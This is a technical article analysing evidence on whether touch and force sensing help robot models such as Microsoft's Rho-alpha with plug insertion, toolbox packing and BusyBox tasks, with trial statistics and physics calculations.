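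With any of these designs, a higher success rate after retraining could come from the extra demonstrations rather than from touch. The user should therefore also test the finished model with its touch readings blanked out. Li and colleagues found that some existing touch models succeeded almost as often without those readings.

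## Inserting a power plug

Plug insertion appears in Microsoft's January videos of Rho-alpha and in the September 2026 trials of the Rho models. Touch should help here because the gripper and the plug's body hide the prongs when a small error matters most.

### The January video

Microsoft prompted the robot to take a power plug and put it in "the bottom socket of the square surge protector". Rho-alpha controlled two UR5e arms equipped with tactile sensors. The video plays at normal speed. According to the caption, the right arm "has difficulty inserting the plug into the outlet", and a person guides it in real time.

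The caption does not include the cause of the problem. The prongs may have missed the holes or caught on the rim, or the plug may have turned in the grip. The caption also omits how the person guided the arm, although the same post lists a 3D mouse as a suitable device.

The episode shows that Rho-alpha could run on a robot with touch sensors and bring a plug to an outlet. It doesn't show that the model could complete an insertion by itself, because a person helped with that step. Microsoft published no touch readings from the episode and no comparable run without the sensors, so nobody outside the company can tell whether touch improved the attempt, made no difference or made it worse. One attempt is also too few to estimate a success rate.

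### From the approach to a seated plug

During the approach, the robot relies mainly on its cameras to carry the plug to a point just in front of the socket. Their precision is limited because the September models shrink each camera view to 256 pixels across. If a view spans 250 millimetres of the table, one pixel covers about a millimetre. A model can often locate an edge more precisely than that, but industrial connectors need sub-millimetre accuracy, according to *Touch2Insert* (2026).

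The angle matters too. On a North American plug, the two flat blades are 12.7 millimetres apart. If the plug sits 5 degrees askew, each blade is off by

(12.7 / 2) × sin 5° ≈ 0.55 mm.

Fingertip sensors can help even at this stage. The gripper hides part of the plug from the cameras, but a sufficiently detailed touch sensor can measure how the plug sits between the fingers.

When the prongs first touch the face of the socket, the socket pushes the plug back toward the hand. If the fingers hold the plug by its sides, this push appears mainly as shear, and the normal force may hardly change. A camera may show nothing unusual until the plug tilts or the arm stalls.

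In *VecTile*, Hou, Zhou and Spiers (2026) demonstrated the importance of shear. They built a thin, flexible pad with 16 silicone nubs, each of which measures force along three axes, and attached one pad to each finger of a gripper. The gripper held a scalpel while the arm moved it towards an inflated balloon. When the robot retreated as soon as the shear at any nub changed by 0.1 newtons, the balloon did not burst in any of the 20 trials. When the robot used the same threshold for normal force instead, the balloon burst before the reading reached the threshold.

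If the prongs miss the holes, the robot has to search by sliding them across the plastic until they drop in. The plug usually blocks the cameras' view of the holes by this point, but fingertip sensors can register the drag of the plastic and the sudden change when a prong enters its hole. Hou and colleagues recorded such a search with a British three-pin plug, whose earth pin is longer than the other two. The readings showed a twisting pattern of shear, consistent with the earth pin touching first and the plug pivoting around it. The robot then made small movements until the earth pin was partly in its hole.

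Researchers have studied this search much less than the insertion that follows for a single robot arm and parts with several prongs, according to *Virtual-force Based Visual Servo for Multiple Peg-in-Hole Assembly with Tightly Coupled Multi-Manipulator* (2024). *Touch2Insert* describes a way to avoid a blind search, in which a touch sensor with a built-in camera captures the cross-sections of the peg and the hole on contact, and software calculates how to line them up. The method assumes that the peg's position and angle in the robot's grip are already known and that the entire hole fits within the sensor's view.

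The prongs must next be lined up parallel to the holes, or they will scrape along one side. A camera can show a large tilt, but not which prong is rubbing. In the recording by Hou and colleagues, the force at this point was concentrated on the right finger, which indicated which way the plug needed to move.

*Robotic Assembly across Multiple Contact Stiffnesses with Robust Force Controllers* (2020) describes a more scripted method for a single peg. The robot slides the peg along the edge of the hole until it touches at two points, then three, and then pivots it into line while pressing lightly on the edge. The peg sometimes pivoted in the two-fingered grip, which made the force measurements less reliable.

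A plug can also enter its holes and then jam. *Compare Contact Model-based Control and Contact Model-free Learning* (2019), a survey of peg-in-hole assembly, describes a peg as jammed when the forces and moments (turning forces) on it are in the wrong proportions. A simplified calculation for one prong shows why these proportions matter more than the strength of the forces.

Suppose the gripper pushes with a force F along a line that runs a distance e to one side of the prong. This creates a moment of Fe, which tilts the prong until it presses against one wall of the hole at the rim and the opposite wall at its tip. If the prong is in the hole to a depth d, each wall pushes back with a force of Fe/d. With a friction coefficient of μ, the two walls together can resist the push with up to 2μFe/d. The prong slides in only if

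F > 2μFe/d, which simplifies to d > 2μe.

The force F cancels out, so pushing harder will not free the prong. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 and an offset of 10 millimetres, the prong jams whenever it is less than 6 millimetres deep. The robot has to push closer to the line of the prong, or back off and try again.

On camera, a jammed plug looks much like one that is moving slowly or has been stopped on purpose by the arm. Fingertip sensors can detect shear rising while the plug stays still. Uneven shear across the pad can also indicate which way the plug is twisting.

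Finally, the plug has to seat fully. The cameras can show the gap closing, and a power strip with an indicator light gives a clear visual signal. In the recording by Hou and colleagues, shear fell as the aligned plug slid in, then rose against the direction of insertion once the plug could go no further. The robot used this rise to determine when to stop pushing.

*MXI-ReTac* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses touch to correct a plan while the arms are carrying it out, so the model can respond to a jam without waiting for the next plan. Each correction takes about 8 milliseconds, compared with 120 for a new plan. In simulation, correcting every two steps instead of every five raised success at pulling out a key from 85% to 100%, but lowered success at inserting a tube from 90% to 80%.

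### A plug test with and without touch

Hou and colleagues also tested how much touch improves plug insertion, using a single UR5e arm, the same type shown in Microsoft's video. They recorded 84 demonstrations at six socket positions. In half of the demonstrations, the operator inserted the plug directly. In the other half, the first attempt failed and the operator corrected it with small movements, so the robot had examples of what to do after a miss.

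They then trained three versions of a small model that does only this task. One used two cameras, another added normal force, and the last had force along all three axes. Each version made 25 attempts at socket positions that were not in the training data. An attempt succeeded if the plug was seated and its indicator light came on within 60 seconds.

| Input | Successes | Inserted on first try | Recovered after a failed first try |
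|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 12 of 25 | 5 | 7 of 20 |
| Cameras and normal force | 16 of 25 | 2 | 14 of 23 |
| Cameras and three-axis force | 22 of 25 | 4 | 18 of 21 |

Touch did not improve the first try and helped only with recovering after a miss. This makes sense because the fingertips have little to measure until the plug meets the socket. The four-success gap between the first two versions could easily be chance. The gap between 12 and 22 successes is much less likely to be, since chance alone would produce one that large only about once in 200 such experiments.

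The result is encouraging for touch in general, but it does not carry over directly to Rho-alpha, because a small model trained on 84 demonstrations may gain more from touch than a large one already trained on many other tasks.

### The September trials without touch

Bagaria and colleagues tested plug insertion on the FR3 Duo, a pair of Franka Research 3 arms. The task was longer than the one in the January video. One arm held a power strip steady while the other pulled out an adapter, turned it and inserted it into a second strip. They fine-tuned each model on about 150 demonstrations.

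Each model attempted the task from the same 30 starting arrangements, with the adapter and power strips in different positions and at different angles. Operators restored the arrangement before each model's turn. A run lasted up to 30 seconds and counted as a success only if the adapter was still in the socket at the end. Nobody was allowed to steer or correct the robot during a scored run. If an operator had to stop the robot because of the model's behaviour, the run counted as a failure.

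Rho-FR3-Duo, the version of Rho trained for this robot, had a success rate 20 percentage points higher than the better of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, or six more successes in 30 runs.

A separate experiment suggests that much of this lead may have come from robot-specific midtraining. Bagaria and colleagues varied how much of it Rho received before learning the plug task. Without any, Rho succeeded in 18 of 30 trials. It succeeded in 23 after one epoch, or one pass through the FR3 Duo recordings, and in 26 after two. The increase from 23 to 26 is small enough to be luck, but the full gain of eight successes would arise by chance only about one time in 25.

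The two rival models went straight from general pretraining to the plug demonstrations, without the intermediate training on FR3 Duo recordings that Rho received. That training gave Rho eight more successes, so it could account for Rho's entire six-success lead. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of training on a particular robot than for the value of Rho's design.

Much of the improvement from midtraining came when the plug started near the edge of the positions in the task's training data. Bagaria and colleagues suspect that the model had learned more about how far the arms can reach and how they move. Fingertip sensors would not help with that part of the task.

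The arms probably helped make up for the missing sense of touch. Their impedance control lets a plug give way a little when it meets the rim of a socket, instead of ramming into it. The model could also try again within the 30 seconds, using new images.

### Learning from a person's corrections

In the January video, the robot needed a person's guidance to complete one insertion. A model that could learn from such help might not need it again. The September models learn from it using FlowDAgger (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method that Microsoft Research developed with partners at two universities.

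FlowDAgger steers the action expert by changing the noise it starts from. With the same images and measurements, the same noise always produces the same movement, so changing the noise is enough to change what the robot does.

When an operator takes over, the software records the movement the arms made during that stretch, including any part the robot made on its own. It then works out what noise would have produced the same movement.

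Working backwards is harder than it sounds. In each of its ten steps, the action expert updates the movement according to

x_new = x_old − 0.1 × v(x_old),

where v is the velocity that the network predicts. Reversing the step gives

x_old = x_new + 0.1 × v(x_old),

with the unknown value on both sides. The software therefore makes a guess and refines it. Suppose that v(x) is simply 2x and that x_new is 0.4, so the right answer is 0.5. Using 0.4 as the first guess for x_old gives 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.48. Putting 0.48 back into the formula gives 0.496, and another round gives 0.4992.

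Skipping this refinement can make the model worse, because errors build up over the ten steps. Murray and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated assembly task with π0.5, which succeeded in 64% of trials before any corrections. Training on noise from a single unrefined pass lowered its success rate to 59%, while training on refined noise raised it to 87%. As a further check, Rho's software runs the recovered noise forwards through the action expert and discards it if the result differs too much from the corrected movement.

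A small network then learns to output the recovered noise by minimizing the squared difference between its output and that noise. Its output stays between −3 and 3, a range that covers 99.7% of ordinary random noise, so the action expert rarely receives values unlike those it saw in training.

Bagaria and colleagues tested human corrections on the plug task, with three trials from each of ten difficult starting positions, in which objects were at the edge of the workspace or at unusual angles. Rho-FR3-Duo, finetuned on 150 demonstrations, succeeded in 20 of the 30 trials. After 15 episodes with human corrections, it succeeded in 28 of 30.

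The operator gave the corrections on the same ten positions that Bagaria and colleagues used for the test, so the result shows how quickly a person can correct a known weakness, but not whether the improvement would carry over to other positions. Murray and colleagues found a smaller gain in their plug test, which used π0.5. Training on 20 episodes with corrections raised success from 60% to 72%, while ordinary finetuning reached 66%.

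The scores also show where the robot failed. Bagaria and colleagues awarded half a point for picking up the plug and half for inserting it correctly. Before the corrections, the robot averaged 83.3%, or 25 points in 30 trials. The 20 successes account for 20 points, which leaves 5 for the ten failures. A failed trial could earn at most half a point, so the robot must have picked up the plug in all ten and failed afterwards. By the same arithmetic, it also picked up the plug in the two failures that remained after the corrections.

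Fingertip sensors might help at that stage, but the stage involves more than contact with the socket. The robot also had to turn the plug and carry it to the second strip, and some failures may have begun during those movements. The large gain from corrections shows that the action expert could already produce most of the necessary movements and lacked only a reliable way to choose them.

Learning from corrections can also make a model worse at other tasks. Kolobov told TechTalks in January that performance on tasks the robot is not currently practising "may degrade, unless care is taken". One remedy is to collect the corrections and update the model at intervals, with older data mixed in. FlowDAgger reduces the problem by leaving the main model unchanged. When Murray and colleagues used it to adapt π0.5 to a simulated hammering task, the average success rate on five other tasks fell from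 96% to 88%, whereas ordinary finetuning cut it to 2%.

The January announcement said Microsoft was still "working toward" this kind of learning, but an early-2026 version of the Microsoft labs page stated that "our work enables Rho-alpha to continually improve during deployment". No published test of Rho-alpha supports the stronger claim. Murray and colleagues reported their results on other companies' models in July, and the results for Rho followed in September. The caption of the plug video does not say whether Rho-alpha learned anything from the help it received.

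The September results show that a robot can become fairly good at inserting plugs without touch, which makes any benefit of touch harder to demonstrate. Even if a version with touch succeeded in all 30 trials, against 26 for the best version without it, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine if touch made no difference. A convincing test would run the same model with and without its touch readings, using more trials or harder starting positions. No such comparison of Rho-alpha is publicly known.

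## Packing a toolbox and operating the BusyBox

Microsoft's January videos also show Rho-alpha packing a toolbox and operating the BusyBox, Microsoft's box of controls for testing robots. In September, Bagaria and colleagues tested Rho models on both kinds of task without touch. Their results give an idea of how well a robot can do these tasks with cameras and proprioception.

### The January toolbox videos

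The robot received two toolbox prompts, "Place the tray into the toolbox and close the toolbox" and "Take the tray out of the toolbox and put it on the table". It was the same pair of touch-equipped UR5e arms as in the plug video. Microsoft mentions human guidance only for the plug, which suggests that the robot handled the toolbox by itself.

Microsoft did not say how many attempts it filmed, and a fairly unreliable robot can still produce a good video. In September, Rho packed a toolbox in 47% of its runs. At that rate, three attempts would have an 85% chance of including at least one success.

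### Where contact matters

The first difficulty is that the two arms may carry unequal loads. Suppose the tray and its tools weigh 1.2 kg, or 11.8 newtons, and the two grippers hold the tray by its end walls, 400 millimetres apart. If the heavier tools shift the centre of mass 100 millimetres towards one end, the nearer arm carries three quarters of the weight, 8.8 newtons, and the other carries 2.9. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 8.8 newtons at the heavy end but only 2.9 at the light end. A camera cannot weigh the tools, but fingertip sensors that measure shear would detect the uneven load as soon as the tray left the table.

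The arms can also pull against each other. Under impedance control, if the two arms' targets are 10 millimetres further apart than the grippers on a rigid tray, each arm stops 5 millimetres short of its target and, at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, pulls outwards with 5 newtons. The two pulls cancel, so the tray stays still and looks normal on camera, but the pulls use up some of the friction that keeps it in the grippers.

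Next, the tray has to go into the toolbox level. Tilting a tray of length L and height h by an angle θ changes the horizontal space it needs to

L cos θ + h sin θ.

A tray 400 millimetres long and 60 millimetres high needs 401.0 millimetres of space when tilted 1 degree and 402.6 millimetres when tilted 3 degrees. It would fit into a 402-millimetre opening at 1 degree but catch at 3 degrees.

Touch could help the robot detect when one end of the tray catches on the toolbox's rim. The toolbox then starts to support that end, so the shear on that gripper's fingers drops while the other gripper still carries its share of the weight. When the tray settles properly, the load on both grippers falls to almost nothing.

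Closing the lid mostly checks the previous step. Bagaria and colleagues note that the lid will not close unless the tray lines up with the sides of the toolbox. Cameras can work well for this check because the lid magnifies the error. A tray that stands 5 millimetres too high halfway between the hinge and the front edge holds the lid open by about 10 millimetres at the front.

A latch is harder to judge by sight because it can look closed without having caught. In many latches, resistance builds until the latch snaps into place, then suddenly drops. A fingertip sensor could detect that drop if the model read the sensor often enough. The January prompt specified only a closed toolbox, whereas the September test also required the robot to engage the latch.

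Taking the tray out is easier to finish, because the table has room for it in many positions. Starting can still be awkward, because the grippers have to grip a tray that sits close to the toolbox walls, and the tray can jam if one end rises faster than the other. The September test did not include this task.

### The September toolbox test

Bagaria and colleagues ran their toolbox test without touch readings on the UR AI Trainer, which also has two UR5e arms. The robot had to lift a tray full of tools and materials, fit it into an open toolbox without tilting the tray or spilling anything, close the lid and latch it.

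Each model learned the task from about 150 demonstrations and then made 30 attempts, under the same rules as in the plug trials. An attempt could last up to 60 seconds, though every model finished sooner.

| Model | Successes in 30 runs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-UR-AI-Trainer | 14 | 46.7% | 30–64% |
| π0.5 | 6 | 20.0% | 10–37% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 5 | 16.7% | 7–34% |

Each interval, calculated from the counts with Wilson's standard formula, is the range of long-run success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Rho's true rate could be anywhere from under a third to almost two thirds.

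Rho was probably better than π0.5 at this task, but the evidence is not overwhelming. If the two models were equally good, a gap of at least eight successes in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in 19. Both models started from the same arrangements, so comparing them run by run could give a firmer answer than comparing totals. The one-run difference between π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 is too small to show which was better.

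As with the plug, robot-specific midtraining may explain some of Rho's lead. That training included packing tools, so Rho may already have learned movements much like those in the test.

None of this shows whether touch would have helped. The 46.7% success rate looks low partly because the robot had to complete four stages in a row. If the stages were independent and equally hard, that rate would mean the robot completed each one about 83% of the time (0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47).

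If touch raised the success rate of seating the tray from 83% to 95% and changed nothing else, the success rate for the whole task would rise only to about 54%. Researchers would need about 800 runs with touch and 800 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. They could learn more from fewer runs by scoring the seating stage separately.

A second task on the same robot suggests where touch might matter. The robot had to pick up two electronic components, each about 38 millimetres long and 13 wide, and put them into the empty compartments of a tray. Rho succeeded in 60% of runs, π0.5 in 40% and GR00T N1.7 in 13.3%. Rho failed more often while picking up the parts, and π0.5 more often while placing them. The graspable surface of each part is about the size of the gripper's fingertips, so a sensor in the fingertips could detect whether the grip was secure before the robot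 moved on. It would be less useful for choosing the right compartment.

### The BusyBox and its six January videos

Microsoft researchers designed the BusyBox to test whether a robot can operate unfamiliar objects that have familiar controls. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (Fortier, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) describes the box as six 3D-printed modules, five with controls and one with a display. The modules snap together in any order and can face any of four directions, so a laboratory can rearrange the box without changing what the controls do.

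The January videos show one task for each type of control, plus one that involves moving the whole box:

| January prompt | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| "Push the green button with the right gripper" | Choose one of four coloured buttons and use the correct arm |
| "Pull out the red wire" | Grip the correct wire and unplug it |
| "Flip the top switch on" | Push the switch over while the other arm holds the box |
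| "Turn the knob to position 5" | Stop at one of six positions, though the gripper may hide the numbers |
| "Rotate the BusyBox clockwise" | Turn the whole box on the table |
| "Move the top slider to position 2" | Stop at one of five positions |

The BusyBox videos are not evidence that Rho-alpha used touch. Their caption does not mention touch sensors or name the robot. Microsoft says the robot in the plug and toolbox videos has tactile sensors, but those videos are in a separate group on the page.

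The robot in the January videos may have been a Trossen Mobile Aloha, a common research robot with two arms. Fortier and colleagues used one to record 1,993 demonstrations and to test other companies' models, and the page for Microsoft's *BusyBox Dataset* names the same robot. But both sources describe the benchmark's data, not the videos, and Microsoft was evaluating Rho-alpha on several kinds of robot at the time.

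### What goes wrong before contact

Fortier and colleagues trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on their demonstrations, all of which used the same arrangement of modules. Both models did fairly well on that arrangement. When the researchers moved or turned some of the modules, both did much worse, even on controls that had stayed in place.

The two models failed in different ways. π0.5 often froze. GR00T N1.6 usually reached for the place where the module had been during training, which suggests that it had memorised arm positions and relied too little on the overhead view. When the wire module was upside down, it often pulled out a wire, but always one of the wrong colour.

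Tactile sensing would do little to prevent these failures. Most happened before the gripper reached the right control, and a wire of the wrong colour feels the same as the right one. Better vision or training on more arrangements would address the problem more directly.

### The September BusyBox test

In September, Bagaria and colleagues tested Rho-YAM-Box on the same six kinds of task. They trained it on about 2,000 demonstrations, far more than for the toolbox. They say these were recorded on the YAM Box, the robot they used for the test, but the earlier dataset page described recordings from an Aloha. Microsoft may have replaced the data or added to it.

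Each model made ten attempts at each kind of task, with a limit of 30 seconds. The controls' starting positions varied, as did the box's position and angle. Bagaria and colleagues do not mention rearranging the modules, so the test probably did not repeat the harder part of the original benchmark.

Rho succeeded in 54 of the 60 runs (90%). π0.5 had the same success rate, and GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, another open VLA, did worse. The 95% interval for 54 successes in 60 runs is about 80% to 95%, so either Rho or π0.5 could be modestly better despite the tie.

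Rho's success rate was 90% on the BusyBox and 47% on the toolbox, but the tasks also differ in length and training data, so the gap does not mean that the toolbox needs touch more. A BusyBox task has a single stage, and four stages in a row at 90% each would succeed only 66% of the time. The BusyBox model also had about 330 demonstrations for each kind of task, roughly twice as many as the toolbox model had for its one long task.

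### Why a switch takes two arms

The switch is the clearest test of force on the BusyBox, because pushing it can move the whole box. Fortier and colleagues kept the box light enough for ordinary research robots to lift, and each arm of an Aloha can lift only 750 grams. Suppose the box weighs 0.7 kg and has a friction coefficient of 0.4 with the table. Friction can then resist a sideways push of at most

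0.4 × 0.7 × 9.81 ≈ 2.7 newtons.

If the switch needs 5 newtons to flip, the box starts to slide before the switch moves, so the second arm has to supply the missing 2.3 newtons to hold the box still. In the demonstrations, the operator did this by putting one gripper into a handle on the side of the box and moving the switch with the other.

The robot can do all this without measuring any force. On the YAM Box, the control software turns the model's output into target positions for the joints. When the switch stops the gripper short of its target, the motors push harder until the switch gives way, so the model only has to learn to aim a little beyond the switch. The bracing arm needs even less control, because the handle rests against the gripper and the arm resists being pushed out of position.

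A wide range of forces will also work. Pushing with 8 newtons flips a 5-newton switch as well as pushing with 6 does, provided the second arm holds the box. Excess force carries some risk, because the resistance vanishes once the switch snaps over and the gripper may lurch into another control. In the tests by Fortier and colleagues, a run failed if it left any other control in a changed position.

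In September, Rho failed only six times in total, so at least four of its ten attempts to flip the switch must have succeeded without touch. A video of Rho-alpha flipping a switch would therefore be little evidence of the role of touch, even if the robot had sensors in its fingertips.

To test touch properly, researchers could use switches that look alike but need very different forces, and count a run as a failure if the robot pushes much harder than necessary. The current BusyBox could not score this test by itself, because its electronics record the positions of the controls but not the forces on them.

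Wire insertion is probably the BusyBox task that could gain most from touch, since the robot has to line up a small connector with its socket, as it does with a power plug. Operators had up to 45 seconds to demonstrate an insertion, compared with 20 for any other task. Fortier and colleagues left insertion out of their main test because neither π0.5 nor GR00T N1.6 could consistently reach a 10% success rate, even on the familiar arrangement. The January videos show wire removal but not insertion, and the September test also covered only removal.

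## Adding force sensing and regulating force

When Microsoft announced Rho-alpha in January, it wrote that efforts were "underway to accommodate modalities such as force". It planned to extend the model to other senses with the same training recipe it had used for touch. By July, its labs page no longer mentioned force. The September models take no force readings, and Bagaria and colleagues discuss touch but not force in their section on future work.

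In July 2026, Microsoft Research published *FM-VLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a robot model with force sensing. The model gives wrist-force readings to π0.5 and is not a version of Rho-alpha. *FM-VLA* and the Rho report have no authors in common, so *FM-VLA* may not be the work Microsoft meant in January.

### What a wrist sensor adds to touch

A wrist sensor sits between the arm and the gripper and measures the whole load that passes from one to the other. It usually gives six numbers, for the force along three axes and the torque around them.

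Suppose a gripper presses a plug against a socket and the socket pushes back with 6 newtons. The wrist sensor registers all 6 however the plug is held, but the fingertip readings depend on the grip. If the plug touches only the two finger pads, each pad carries 3 newtons of shear, which a pad that measures only normal force will largely miss. If the back of the plug rests against the gripper's palm and the palm takes 4 of the 6 newtons, each pad carries only 1.

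Torque can help locate the contact. A sideways force of 2 newtons on the tips of the prongs, 150 millimetres from the sensor, produces a torque of 0.3 newton-metres. The same force on the outside of a finger, 100 millimetres from the sensor, produces 0.2 newton-metres. Dividing torque by force gives the distance, so software can work out which part of the hand or plug has hit something. The pads on the inside of the fingers may not register a knock on the outside.

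The sensor also carries the gripper. A 0.9 kg gripper weighs 8.8 newtons, more than the push from the socket in this example, so software has to subtract that weight, adjusting for the hand's angle. If the arm accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the gripper's inertia adds another 1.8 newtons, which could be mistaken for contact force.

Some arms have no wrist sensor and estimate the external force from the torques in their joints. A force of 5 newtons acting half a metre from a joint adds 2.5 newton-metres of torque. If the arm's own weight already puts 40 newton-metres on the joint, a 2% error in that figure is 0.8 newton-metres, which looks like a force of 1.6 newtons at the gripper.

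Rough force readings are often good enough. According to Xiang and colleagues, even a very imprecise measurement of the direction of force and torque can guide a peg towards its hole. They also describe robots that open doors by following the direction of least resistance, or that release an object once the forces show that a person is holding it firmly.

### Detecting contact and regulating force

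A robot detects contact when it registers an event such as a plug hitting the rim of a socket. It regulates force when it keeps the force near a chosen value, such as 5 newtons while wiping a dish. A robot that only detects contact can stop or retreat, but to regulate force it also needs a way to correct the force while contact continues.

Robots can control force to some extent without measuring it. Under impedance control, an arm at rest pushes like a stretched spring, with a force of

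F = K(x_target − x),

where K is the stiffness of the spring, x_target the target position and x the arm's actual position. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a target 10 millimetres beyond a surface produces 500 × 0.010 = 5 newtons. Moving the target to 4 millimetres beyond the surface reduces the force to 2 newtons. A model that outputs only positions can therefore push harder or more gently by moving its target.

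The accuracy of the force depends on how well the robot estimates the surface's position. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, if the dish is 2 millimetres lower than estimated, the arm pushes with 4 newtons instead of 5. At 2,000 newtons per metre, the same 2 millimetres would change the force by 4 newtons. A softer spring reduces this error but makes the arm easier to push off course. A sideways force of 5 newtons displaces the arm by 10 millimetres at the lower stiffness and by 2.5 millimetres at the higher one.

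A model can also learn to push from demonstrations if the recording stores the operator's target, 10 millimetres inside the dish. If the recording stores only the gripper's actual position, the target is on the dish's surface and the formula gives no force.

The September Rho models output no value for force or stiffness. On the UR5e and Franka arms, which use impedance control, they can still influence force in the way just described.

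Researchers have added force sensing or control to VLAs in three main ways. They give the model force readings as an extra input, have it output a target force for a controller to track, or run a fast force-control loop beneath a slower model.

### Force as an extra input

*ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added force readings to π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The single robot arm estimated external force and torque itself, without a wrist sensor. An added module combines these six force and torque values with the backbone's output, and a router in the module sends each piece of information to one of four small networks. The result guides the action expert. The model still outputs only gripper positions and openings.

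They trained it on about 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks: pressing a pump bottle, inserting a plug, inserting a USB drive, wiping a whiteboard and peeling a cucumber. They compared it with π0 without force input, and with a version that added raw force readings to the proprioceptive input.

| Test | No force | Raw force added | ForceVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success on the five tasks | 37.3% | 40.2% | 60.5% |
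| Average success under changed conditions | 38.9% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| One model trained on four tasks together | 5.0% | 42.5% | 67.5% |
| Average length of a cucumber peel | 10.3 cm | 13.2 cm | 14.1 cm |

Raw force readings raised the average across five tasks by only 2.9 percentage points, and they lowered the average under changed conditions. The largest drop, from 60% to 30%, came when the researchers blocked part of the view. The readings helped much more with peeling, where the blade has to stay pressed against a curved surface, and when one model had to learn four tasks.

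ForceVLA's larger gains are harder to attribute to force. Its added module also reprocesses the image and language information, and Yu and colleagues did not test the module without force readings, so some of the improvement may come from the module itself.

Success depended heavily on where the force readings entered the model. In a separate comparison, π0 without force succeeded in 45% of trials. Sending force through a similar set of small networks before the backbone cut this to 0%, while simply attaching the readings after the backbone raised it to 60%. The full ForceVLA design reached 80%. These results support Kolobov's decision to route touch around Rho-alpha's backbone.

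Force readings are also irrelevant during much of a task, such as when the robot reaches for an object. *FR-VLA* (2026) describes a model that uses the images and instruction to estimate how much force matters at each moment, and adjusts the readings' influence to match. The model had the highest average success rate in tests on five tasks and two types of robot.

FM-VLA uses past force readings as a memory. A button moves so little that camera images before and after a press can look alike, so a robot told to press it three times may lose count. Li and colleagues recorded the forces at the right wrist of a two-armed AgiBot G1 robot. A network compresses the readings since the start of the task into eight lists of numbers and passes them to the action expert. This adds about 3 milliseconds to the 61 that π0.5 takes to produce a plan.

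On three tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 15 of 54 trials and FM-VLA in 45. But FM-VLA also received the arm positions from the last second, and that addition alone raised the total to 22. The rise from 22 to 45 is therefore the better measure of what force contributed. All of it came from the two counting tasks:

| Task | Arm positions only | Arm positions and force |
|---|---|---|
| Find a block under one of two cups | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
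| Press a button one to three times | 2 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Wipe a bowl one to three times | 2 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

The robot had to count contacts, not hold a particular pressure. A press counted if the button clicked, and a wipe counted if the sponge stayed in contact from one side of the bowl to the other. The software smoothed the readings by mixing 30% of each new measurement with 70% of the previous smoothed value. A sudden rise from 0 to 10 newtons would appear as 3, 5.1 and 6.6 newtons in the first three readings, spread over about a tenth of a second. That delay has little effect on counting but would matter if the robot had to limit the force of an impact.

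### Force as an extra output

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile-VLA*, extended π0 so that it outputs a target force along with each target position. Sensors in the fingertips measure normal and shear forces. When the measured force is too far from the target, a controller shifts the position command:

command = target position + G × (target force − measured force)

The gain G sets how far the command moves for each newton of error. The controller moves the gripper to regulate the force on the outside world, and changes the gripper's opening to regulate the grip on the object.

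The spring example shows what the measurement adds. Suppose the target force is 5 newtons, the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre (0.5 newtons per millimetre) and the gain is 8 millimetres per newton. If the dish is 2 millimetres lower than expected, the original target lies only 8 millimetres beyond its surface, and the force settles where

F = 0.5 × [8 + 8 × (5 − F)], so F = 4.8 newtons.

Without the correction, the arm would push with 4 newtons. Measuring the force reduces the error from 1 newton to 0.2.

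Huang and colleagues tested whether the model could connect force to words. They trained it on 100 demonstrations of inserting a USB plug "softly" and 100 of inserting it "hard", then tested it with words that were not in the training data.

| Instruction for the USB plug | Tactile-VLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| "softly" (trained) | 0.51 N | 2.41 N |
| "gently" (new) | 0.75 N | 2.35 N |
| "firmly" (new) | 1.98 N | 2.72 N |
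| "hard" (trained) | 2.57 N | 2.68 N |
| "harder" (new) | 2.94 N | 2.29 N |

Unlike π0, Tactile-VLA applied more force when told "hard" than when told "softly". This carried over to a charger, even though the charger demonstrations had no instructions about force. Tactile-VLA applied 4.68 newtons for "softly" and 9.13 for "hard", while π0 applied 6.61 and 5.69.

These results are good evidence that a VLA can choose between gentle and firm contact, but weaker evidence that it can regulate force precisely, because the forces are reported without the targets the model set.

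The training data may also have disadvantaged π0. People recorded the demonstrations with a handheld gripper, which captures where the gripper was but not a target position beyond the surface. A model that learns only positions could therefore have received nearly identical training data for soft and hard insertions.

Tactile-VLA succeeded in 90% of charger trials and 35% of USB trials, compared with 40% and 5% for π0. Since π0 had neither touch readings nor force targets, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Tactile-VLA also lifted fragile objects without visibly deforming them, succeeding in all ten attempts with a blueberry and nine of ten with a paper box, while π0 failed every attempt with both.

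A robot that can regulate force still has to choose the right amount. After training on whiteboards, Tactile-VLA wiped chalk off a blackboard in only 15% of trials. A version that periodically reviewed its progress in words succeeded in 80%. When its first attempt at 3.5 newtons left the chalk in place, it described the force as too low and increased it to 6.7 newtons.

### A fast force loop beneath a slow model

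Force can build up considerably while a robot carries out a single plan. If the target moves into a surface at 20 millimetres per second and the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre, the force rises by 5 newtons in half a second, but by only 0.1 newtons in 10 milliseconds.

Corrections must also be gradual. In the low-dish example, the uncorrected force is 4 newtons, 1 newton short. If the arm made the whole correction at once, the commanded position would move 8 millimetres deeper and the force would jump to 8 newtons. The next correction would put the commanded position 16 millimetres above the dish, and the arm would lose contact. A controller avoids this by making small corrections and measuring the force after each one.

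*FAVLA* (2026) describes a model with this division of labour. A large vision-language model interprets the images, the instruction and the history of forces, and predicts how much the contact force will soon change. A small action expert uses the latest force readings to refine the movements, and runs more often when the larger model predicts a rapid change.

On five precise, contact-heavy tasks with real robots, FAVLA succeeded in 88.8% of trials on average, 19.2 percentage points more than the best rival model. It also reduced peak forces, which is more direct evidence of force control than a success rate. But the 19.2-point lead is between whole models, so it does not show how much force sensing or the faster loop contributed.

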